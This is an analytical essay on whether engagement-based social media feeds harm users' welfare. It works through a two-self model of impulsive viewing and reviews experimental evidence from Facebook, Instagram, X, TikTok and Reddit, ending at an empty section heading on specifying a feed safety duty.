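Suppose one feed shows cooking videos and another shows prank clips. Each item takes time that would be worth 1 to the user if she spent it on something else. After each item, she continues to the next with probability q, so a session averages 1/(1 − q) items. A cooking video is worth 1.2 to her and q is 0.5, so a session averages two items and leaves her 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 better off. A prank clip is worth 0.9 and q is 0.9, so a session averages ten items and leaves her 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 worse off. A company that judged the feeds by session length would choose the prank clips.

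A wholly reflective user would never open the prank feed, though, because she would know that the average visit leaves her worse off. The company would then record no sessions. Long sessions can therefore coincide with low welfare only if something other than her considered judgement keeps her watching.

Kleinberg and colleagues add an impulsive self that shares control of the session. Each item appeals to this self with probability p, which they call "moreishness", and when one does, the user goes straight to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self chooses whether to stay. While interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Once it loses interest, each further item is worth nothing to it but still takes time it values at W. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed, taking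 into account what the impulsive self is likely to do.

A session then lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user's expected welfare is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the term with q covers the items she wanted, and the term with p covers those she watched on impulse afterwards. The table shows a feed with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session | Average welfare per session |
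|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

As the company makes its feed harder to stop using, the user's sessions triple in length while her welfare from using it falls to zero. Engagement peaks at that point, because if the company goes one step further, she quits altogether.

Longer sessions can also mean that the feed has improved. If the company starts from the top row and finds videos that hold her interest better, so that q rises to 0.6, sessions lengthen to 2.5 items and her welfare rises to 5. If it raises p to one third instead, sessions also lengthen to 2.5 items, but her welfare falls to 3.5. The company can't tell these cases apart by session length. In the model, it is trying to maximise her welfare, and it fails because it assumes that her behaviour shows what she wants.

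Moreish items are often more valuable too. A funny clip, for example, can be both. Suppose v starts at 2 and rises by 0.2 for each 0.1 that the company adds to p. Welfare and engagement then rise together until sessions average three items. After that, welfare declines, while engagement keeps growing until sessions average a little over seven.

Better content can also lower engagement when impulse plays no part. Suppose a man wants to fix a dripping tap, and each video he watches takes time worth 1 to him. One clear video worth 6 would give him a net gain of 5, while a drawn-out series of four episodes worth 2 each would give him a net gain of 4. The series produces more engagement but benefits him less. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or, like the series, hold interest for longer while giving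 less value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

The basic model explains why people spend longer on a feed than they would like. It doesn't explain why anyone would keep using a feed that leaves them worse off on average, because in the model the reflective self foresees the loss and stays away. People would keep using such a feed only if they underestimated their own impulsiveness, ended up in it without deciding to (for example, by opening a video a friend sent), or lost something by staying away. The model also leaves out habits that build up over time. It counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which a preference theorist would accept more readily than a hedonist would.

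A system that could estimate both the benefits and drawbacks of following a recommendation would sometimes do best to recommend nothing. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose a system that suggests a place to visit only if the outing will probably be worth the journey, and they test the idea on simulated travellers. A feed that followed the same rule would end when it ran out of posts worth the user's time.

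### What happened when people left

Economists have paid people to leave social media to test whether they benefit. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran the best-known experiment before the 2018 American midterm elections, published as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They randomly chose 580 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 who kept using the site, according to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of tools for limiting Facebook use. The comparison included only people who had been willing to leave for about $100 or less, so it excluded the most attached users.

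Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, watched more television, and used other social media less. Their well-being, measured by a set of survey questions, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news, which counts as a loss on an objective-list account of welfare. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

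A much larger experiment, with 35,000 participants (PetaPixel, 2025), took place before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, compares people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, points out that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

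An improvement of 0.06 would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The comparison group also took a week off, so the estimate excludes any lasting benefit from that week. Even so, it would be hard to argue from effects this small that Facebook was making most of its adult users miserable.

It is still odd that people demand money to give up social media when using it slightly lowers their mood on average. *The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021) suggests that people read others' posts to get attention for their own, which would make reading a chore they put up with for the attention. But people who quit lose both the attention and the chore, so if they valued attention mainly because it made them happy, their mood should have dropped. The explanation works better if they value attention for some other reason, such as status.

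Engagement and welfare could also have diverged in three other ways. A student loses self-control and watches for an hour when she meant to watch for ten minutes. Her friend would gladly give up TikTok if everyone else did, but he keeps using it because he won't quit alone. A classmate who never installed the app is worse off because he no longer understands the jokes at lunch. In TikTok's data, the student's hour looks like a success and the friend looks like a loyal user, while the classmate doesn't appear.

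### Loss of self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song measured self-control in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They tracked about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who spent around two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use, for about three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. Other participants got a tool for setting their own time limits in advance, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to use. They weren't paid to use it, and over twelve weeks it reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%.

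The researchers then fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 45 minutes a day for the average participant. This is higher than the 16% because people could get around their limits, some underestimated their self-control problems, and each lapse builds a habit that increases later use. Unlike the 16%, the 31% depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment also ran in the first months of the pandemic, when people had unusually few other things to do.

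In the feed from the table, 31% of use would be unwanted at a p of about 0.47, and the user would still get 3.1 of the 4 units of welfare that she would get with no impulse at all. Real feeds may be very different, but the example shows how someone can waste almost a third of her time on a service and still be right to use it. The 31% estimate is also compatible with low rates of addiction, because many people who lose a little time against their wishes have no clinical symptoms.

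### Traps and costs to non-users

In the collective-trap study, the average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone at the university to quit. Self-control can't explain these results, since Bursztyn and colleagues show that fully rational people could make both choices. The usual measure of consumer surplus compares using TikTok with being the only one to quit, and leaves out a world without TikTok, which the average user would prefer to either.

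The two-self model can describe the same situation through W, the value of what the user would otherwise be doing. If her friends spend the evening on TikTok, an evening away from it is worth less to her, so W falls and the app becomes worth opening even though it hasn't improved.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026) found that many students who didn't use TikTok wanted it gone too. Of the 336 non-users surveyed, defined as students who hadn't used TikTok in the past month, 83% would have paid for the users to lose access, and the average was $65. For Instagram the figures were 56% and $39, but they come from only 25 students. Across users and non-users, the average student would have paid $43 to remove TikTok from campus for four weeks.

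A non-user might want TikTok gone because she feels left out, dislikes the company, or dislikes seeing her friends on their phones. The researchers' comparison with map apps helps rule out general dislike among users, but not among non-users, because 99.8% of the students asked about maps used them.

Even if the others on campus had been asked to leave TikTok, the average user would still have wanted $39 to follow them. Students may enjoy being among the few who still have access. An agreement to quit would be unstable because each student would be tempted to go back. A personal time limit doesn't help either, because a student who sticks to it is still left out of what her friends are doing.

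Aral and colleagues estimate that a user's own connections account for between 8.1% and 23.7% of a platform's value. They measured what friends add to using a platform, so even a low share does not rule out a trap, which depends on what a person suffers by staying away.

The study's main weakness is that no campus ever carried out a mass deactivation. The researchers told students that one would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up, but no university came near that figure. They admit that their wording came close to deception. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance that enough people would sign up at 45% on average, and those who thought this more likely were no less willing to pay. The students who took part may also have been unusually tired of social media. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who took part said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared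 with a much lower but still substantial 39% of those who declined.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

These experiments concern whole services. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines the ranking itself. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that each person's engagement-based feed would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see others like them.

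| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with newest-first feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

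Users preferred the engagement feed overall, so the ranking did reflect something they wanted. But the preference was tiny, even though Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the service with this feed. For political tweets, users preferred the newest-first feed. Engagement ranking also made readers both angrier and happier, and a hedonist would have to weigh these effects against each other.

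Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person, by choosing the ten each user most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore please them but leave them knowing less about how their opponents think. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without such hostility, they cut it sharply and avoided tilting the feed towards the user's own side.

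The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they rated tweets one by one, which isn't how people read a feed. X has also changed its ranking several times since 2023. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of ranking, which the deactivation experiments can't do. It may understate the gap, because engagement ranking had already shaped the newest-first feed. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors learn to write what it promotes.

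### Whether the answers can be trusted

Most of this evidence relies on what people say about themselves. People whom researchers pay to quit Facebook know they have quit, and may report feeling better because they expect to. People may also say they want less political anger because saying so sounds respectable.

Some of the evidence comes from behaviour, though. People set limits on their own access to apps, and they used Facebook less after the payments stopped. In the trap study, students' answers could have cost them money. None of this proves that people were better off, since a month away might break a habit that was doing them good. But expecting to feel better could raise people's mood scores without leading them to set limits on their phones, so expectation is unlikely to explain all the results.

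A more serious difficulty is that quitting a platform differs from changing its ranking. Someone who leaves Facebook loses the feed, but also messages, event invitations and perhaps a university group. If losing the feed raised her mood by 0.15 standard deviations and losing everything else lowered it by 0.09, the experiment would show a gain of 0.06, and a better feed might have helped her more than leaving. The gain could also come entirely from the hour she no longer spends on Facebook. A new ranking that kept her there just as long would then do nothing for her. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* notes that most users want something narrower than abstaining, such as scrolling through the news feed less while still posting to a group.

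Felton (2026) adds in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that quitting social media for a few weeks isn't the reverse of joining for years. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep doing so during three weeks without Instagram, while a boy who joins for the first time might pick up the habit in that time. A longer break could help more, or its benefits could fade as people get used to it.

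Felton's main point is that in nearly all trials one person leaves while her friends stay, so the trials can't measure what happened when a whole generation joined. Someone who has left still hears about posts from her friends and may be affected by their moods. She misses plans they make online, and her school or sports club may assume that everyone has an account. Small effects in these trials are therefore compatible with large effects of mass adoption, but they don't show that such effects exist, and Felton doesn't claim that they do.

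### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would change the ranking for whole groups at once. Researchers could randomly assign some schools or campuses to feeds that give more weight to stated preferences, and keep engagement ranking at the others. Messages, groups and accounts would stay the same, so any difference would come from the ranking. The trial would have to include students who don't use the service. It would also have to last at least a year, because people can take months to adapt to a changed recommender.

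The trial would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, a trial that assigns people individually needs about 4,400 in each group. Assigning whole schools requires more people, because pupils at the same school resemble one another and each extra pupil adds less information. If 2% of the variation in mood lies between schools, and 200 pupils take part at each, the trial needs about five times as many people, or about 109 schools in each group. But if changing the feed for everyone together had an effect of 0.2, as Felton's argument allows, about ten schools in each group might be enough.

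The researchers would have to follow pupils across all their apps, because a school could otherwise appear to have escaped one engagement-driven feed when its pupils had only switched to another. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues organised a challenge in which groups of peers cut their use of TikTok and Instagram together. The participants moved to other social apps more than people who had left on their own in earlier trials.

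Companies could run cheaper tests of the two-self model now. They could insert a pause into randomly chosen sessions and count how many people leave. The pause gives people who were watching on impulse a chance to stop, while those who are still interested will usually carry on. Companies could also ask people after a session how glad they were to have spent the time. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if impulse tends to outlast interest, and eventually rises in the opposite case. A third warning sign would be sessions getting longer while fewer people open the app.

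These tests would detect a loss of self-control but not a trap, because a trapped user may be glad, on any given evening, that she didn't miss out. To find traps, researchers would have to have a whole school use the changed feed for a year and then vote on whether to keep it. If the pupils slept better, felt no worse and voted to keep a feed that they used less, engagement would have been a poor guide to their welfare. If they voted to bring the old feed back, the vote would be much better evidence for engagement ranking than the time they had spent on that feed.

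## How much harm does the ranking itself cause?

Engagement can be a poor guide to welfare even if ranking does little damage, so the size of the damage needs evidence of its own. Arguments about it often mix up three comparisons:

- **Platform effect:** life with the platform against life without it.
- **Ranking effect:** a ranked feed against a time-ordered feed on the same platform.
- **Objective effect:** a feed ranked for one objective, such as engagement, against a feed ranked for another, such as what users say they want.

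Suppose a girl would rate her week at 60 out of 100 without Instagram, 58 with a time-ordered Instagram feed, 55 with one ranked for engagement, and 61 with one ranked by her stated preferences. Using Instagram with the engagement-ranked feed lowers her rating by 5 points, and the ranking accounts for 3 of them. Switching to a feed ranked by her stated preferences would raise her rating by 6 points, one more than quitting Instagram would. In a different case, the platform could do serious harm without the ranking contributing to it, for instance if she was miserable because of messages her classmates sent her.

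A safety duty on ranking can change only the ranking effect and the objective effect. The deactivation experiments measured the platform effect, so they provide only indirect evidence about such a duty. Milli and colleagues compared a ranked feed with a time-ordered one, but they recorded immediate reactions to individual tweets. Other researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks or months.

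### Facebook and Instagram in time order

The best-known test of the ranking effect took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change real users' feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting users to feeds that showed the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the default ranking. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram.

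People with time-ordered feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uvcivil posts. But the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge or on affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

Andy Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, gave some reasons for caution in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Political news made up only about 6% of people's feeds. Untrustworthy sources made up less than 3%, and that share remained small even when the time-ordered feed almost doubled it. Some participants had been on Facebook for more than a decade, and they also got information from television, friends and colleagues.

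Two companion experiments came closer to measuring an objective effect. In one, Facebook showed people about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. In the other, it removed reshared posts. Neither change detectably altered political attitudes. People who saw no reshares knew less about the news, because reshares had carried most of the political news in their feeds.

Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) treated this research as evidence against the idea that Facebook could produce kinder, better-informed citizens by relying less on engagement. The results count against the particular changes the researchers tried. But none of those changes replaced engagement with another objective for ranking the whole feed, so most of the possible alternatives remain untested.

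In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenge the experiment's comparison group. They point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the default feed in the experiment was not Facebook's ordinary feed. Using another dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

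Guess and colleagues reported that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so any correction is rough. If the emergency changes cut the share by 24% from election day until the trial ended, an ordinary ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the time-ordered feed. If they cut it throughout the trial, it would have had 22% less. Ranking probably still reduced such content, but by less than the published 40.9%.

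The finding about attitudes is harder to correct. The trial compared a time-ordered feed with an unusually cautious ranked one, and Facebook's ordinary ranking might have looked worse. Michael Wagner, the research's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. The timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

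### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took a ranked feed away from people who were used to one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both removing the ranked feed and introducing it. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they paid 4,965 active American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or time-ordered, for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the users had previously been on the ranked feed and the rest on the time-ordered one, so the researchers could compare people who switched in either direction with similar people who kept their existing feed.

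| Effect, in standard deviations | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
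| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of conservatism on these questions to about the 55th. If switching off reversed this shift, the combined attitudes should have moved back by about the same amount. They didn't, and a lack of participants doesn't explain why, because the off comparison had 3,759 people and the on comparison only 1,206.

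Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the time-ordered one and 27% more from political activists. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the study, their time-ordered feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched it on.

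A time-ordered feed can thus preserve the effects of earlier ranking. The earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram may have shown how little people change when ranking stops, without showing how much ranking had already changed them. Another possible explanation is that people who chose a time-ordered feed were unusual. They were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

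It is also debatable whether the shift was a harm. Caring more about inflation or crime doesn't make anyone's life worse on any of the usual accounts of welfare, and a feed that moved people to the left would raise the same question. Critics can still object that a company moved its users' politics without their noticing. The result is some of the best field evidence that a feed changes what people think. It doesn't confirm Russell's theory that feeds make people extreme to make them easier to predict, because these users moved towards one side without becoming more hostile to the other.

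### Ranking for something other than engagement

Researchers can measure the effects of ranking without a company's help by using browser extensions to reorder people's feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 American X users in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts with at least four. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

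After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees, respectively.

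People shown fewer flagged posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when asked in their feed. A survey after the experiment found no such difference, so the effect on mood probably faded quickly. Neither change measurably affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted.

A longer trial covered more platforms and more ways of ranking. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe how they changed the feeds of American desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the same election. Their main sample had 9,386 people, whom they divided between the platforms' own rankings and five alternatives:

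- one favoured posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- one did the same and also moved insults and moral outrage down the feed
- one replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties
- one replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- one added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, enough to reverse about two and a half years of its average growth in America. The versions that demoted outrage or added news had the clearest effects, each lowering the index by just over 0.04 standard deviations.

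In the trial, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. The trial found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

The polarisation result is fairly weak on its own. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, which would give about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent and none of the effects were real. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and questions inside the feed showed no effects, according to the team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. In the result's favour, all five versions moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar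 size. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same ranking in an app might do more.

The objective effects that researchers have measured are therefore small. But these rankings were designed to improve political feeling, not to help people sleep or feel less lonely, so their failure to improve well-being is weak evidence about what a feed built for that purpose could do.

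### Mental health

Some of the strongest evidence that social media harms young people's mental health comes from Facebook before it had a feed. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used this staggered rollout to compare students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) quote this figure for comparison with their own in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*.

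Because whole colleges gained access together, the estimate includes effects on students who never joined. It is therefore better evidence of Facebook's effect on a community than a trial in which scattered volunteers quit. But engagement ranking can't have caused the harm, because Facebook didn't launch its News Feed until September 2006, and before then students mostly looked up one another's profiles. Braghieri and colleagues suspected that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. A ranked feed might make such comparisons more frequent, but a study of Facebook before it had one can't test that.

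The X experiment provides some evidence on the ranking effect among adults. Switching the algorithm on raised dissatisfaction with life by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations. The reported P value implies a confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.10, so the effect could be as large as that of Facebook's arrival at colleges. The estimate for switching the algorithm off is more precise, and any reduction in dissatisfaction was probably smaller than 0.03 standard deviations.

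In a trial with 664 desktop users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. A classifier rated content as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations among users with the filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

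In a second comparison group, the extension hid the same proportion of posts regardless of toxicity. That group got no worse, so missing posts alone don't explain the result. People with the toxicity filter felt lonelier, and the harm was greater when more of their feed came from peers. Rude posts often come from friends and political allies, and hiding them also hides what the people around a user are arguing about.

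This result is surprising and comes from only 664 participants, so it needs to be replicated. The much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which included a version that demoted toxic posts, found no overall effect on well-being, though demoting a post is milder than hiding it. The smaller study's result is compatible with the drop in anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured, because someone can feel calmer while scrolling and lonelier a month later. It also means that a feed that looks more pleasant may not be healthier.

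All of these feed experiments recruited adults. For teenagers, the evidence mainly concerns the platform effect, and reviewers interpret it very differently. Makarin and Mandile (2025), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, conclude that causal research consistently finds social media harmful to mental health, across platforms and methods, but they advise regulators to be cautious because users get a lot of value from these services. Mansfield (2025), in a Lancet journal on child and adolescent health, argues that repeated shortcomings in the research have led understanding of these harms "astray". A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the literature did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level.

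These verdicts conflict less than they appear to. Social media could harm many people a little, as the causal studies suggest, without explaining most of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. None of the three reviews settles how much of any harm comes from ranking.

The University of Bristol briefing *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* addresses ranking more directly. It draws on a 2026 study of adolescents that used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from what participants tell them. Such research can show how a feed might hurt someone, for example by repeatedly recommending posts about a subject she is trying to avoid, but it can't estimate how often that happens.

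### Tests with automated accounts

Campaigners and regulators often rely on evidence from test accounts rather than real users. In 2023 Amnesty International reported on a test in which automated TikTok accounts posed as 13-year-olds and showed an interest in videos about mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half the videos in their feeds were potentially harmful ones about mental health, roughly ten times as many as TikTok showed to accounts with no such interest.

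This is good evidence about exposure. The researchers controlled what each account watched, so the difference between the accounts must come from how the system responded to their behaviour. Real teenagers also differ in their friends, searches and moods, so the same comparison is much harder to make with them.

But a program can't become depressed, so the test can't show whether the feed makes teenagers depressed. The program also watches every sad video to the end, whereas a girl might watch three, feel uneasy and look for something funny. The test can't show how many teenagers behave enough like the program to get a similar feed. When another group ran a comparable test in 2022, TikTok objected that it didn't reflect the experience of real people. A count of "potentially harmful" videos may also include some that help, such as a young man's account of how he recovered.

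Researchers can fill part of this gap by asking teenagers to donate their viewing histories, which would show how many of them get such feeds. Linking those histories to mood surveys would not show whether the feeds make teenagers unhappy, because unhappy teenagers may seek out sad videos. To measure harm, someone has to change the ranking for real people and see how they fare.

For some content, a regulator can act on exposure alone. Britain requires platforms to protect children from content that encourages suicide, and enforcing that duty does not require showing that the average viewer gets worse. An automated account that repeatedly receives such videos is therefore direct evidence that a platform has failed in its duty.

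### What an average can hide

In 2017 Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died from an act of self-harm. In 2022 the coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way, and that algorithms had supplied some of it without her requesting it. A single death like hers would not noticeably change an average across millions of users.

Suppose a ranking change makes 2% of teenagers worse off by one standard deviation and leaves the rest unaffected. On a service with ten million teenagers, 200,000 would be badly affected. The average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, which most reviewers would call negligible. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that average, four times as many as in the whole Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

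A study would need far fewer people if it focused on teenagers likely to be at risk. If researchers could identify in advance a tenth of teenagers that included everyone at risk, the average effect in that tenth would be 0.2, and about 390 people in each group would be enough. They could look for teenagers with earlier depression or poor sleep, for example. They would have to choose the subgroup before seeing any results, to guard against false positives.

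Exposure can be just as uneven. Guess said that the median Facebook user got just over half of their feed from politically like-minded sources, but that about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of theirs from such sources. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a July 2026 study from the same collaboration, which found that most users rarely saw posts from sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods, and that removing those posts didn't measurably change beliefs. The finding about most users doesn't show what happens to the minority who see such posts often.

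### Slow changes and changes in other people

Short trials also miss slow changes. Researchers can study these by following the same people before and after a company changes its platform for its own reasons. Mandile's *The Dark Side of Social Media* compares Dutch people who had Instagram accounts with those who used only other platforms, before and after Instagram moved to a ranked feed in 2016. Instagram also launched Stories, its disappearing posts, that August, so this comparison can't easily separate the effects of the two changes.

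A trial with scattered participants also doesn't change what people post. Imagine a commentator whose provocative posts get a million views a month, 100 of them from people in a trial. If a new ranking halves how often participants see her posts, she loses 50 views and carries on as before, but if the platform makes the change for everyone, she loses half a million and has a strong reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect creators to adapt this way, so they think their trial understates what a platform could achieve. But creators could also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, as publishers did with engagement, and then the trial would overstate the benefit.

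Friends and institutions matter too. The argument that Felton makes about people who quit alone also applies to someone whose feed changes while everyone else's stays the same. Let W(own, others) stand for a person's welfare, given her own feed and everyone else's. The usual trial measures

W(new, old) − W(old, old),

whereas a rule for the whole platform would produce

W(new, new) − W(old, old).

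The difference between them, W(new, new) − W(new, old), is how much she gains or loses when everyone else's feed changes too. The usual trial does not estimate this difference, which includes the effects of changes in what her friends talk about, how they treat her, and which stories newspapers publish.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can answer that all this explains why harm might have gone unnoticed but isn't evidence that it exists. If supporters of regulation can dismiss every small effect because the study was too short, too local or relied too much on averages, no result could count against them. The effects that studies missed might also be benefits. Few people would have predicted that hiding rude posts would make anyone lonelier, and an order to hide them on every platform might have made many people worse off before anyone knew. On this view, those who want to restrict a service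 have to show first that it causes harm.

There is no experimental basis for requiring every feed to be time-ordered or to demote angry posts, which is a good argument against requiring a particular ranking. Regulators also should not treat gaps in the evidence as evidence of harm, because that reasoning could justify almost any rule.

The reply is weaker when a trial's limits suggest a testable prediction. Critics of the Facebook and Instagram experiment said people might have changed before it began. On a different platform, Gauthier and colleagues then switched a feed on as well as off and found an effect in only one direction.

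### A trial on the scale of a platform

A school trial like the one described earlier would detect effects that pass between classmates, but not how creators respond to a change in ranking, because they write for audiences far beyond one school. To measure that response, a company would have to change the ranking objective for most users in whole markets, preferably ones with their own languages so that few posts cross between them.

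Suppose a company has 40 such markets. In 20, chosen at random, it could move 90% of users to a feed ranked by stated preferences and leave the other 10% on engagement ranking. In the remaining 20, it would move only 10% and leave 90% on engagement ranking. Researchers could then estimate W(new, new), W(old, new), W(new, old) and W(old, old), and separate the effect of a person's own feed from the effect of everyone else's.

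A trial with forty markets could detect an effect smaller than the gain from six weeks without Facebook. If average mood in different markets would drift apart by about 0.05 standard deviations during the trial anyway, and each market had many thousands of participants, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.044 standard deviations between the two sets of markets.

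The trial should last at least two years and include new users from their first day, since the results on X suggest that early exposure has lasting effects. Like the school trial, it should survey people who don't use the service. Hospital records could reveal changes in self-harm that are too rare to show up in surveys. The company would also have to log every other change to its ranking, so that researchers know during the trial if the comparison group's feed has changed.

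If none of these measures changed in any group, a duty on ranking would lose much of its justification. If only people with the new feed benefited, a switch that is easy to use and stays on might give users most of what they need. But if people still on the old feed improved almost as much as their neighbours with the new one, most of the gain would come from changes in what other people post, which users can't get by changing their own settings.

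## Can a safety duty for a feed be specified, tested and enforced?

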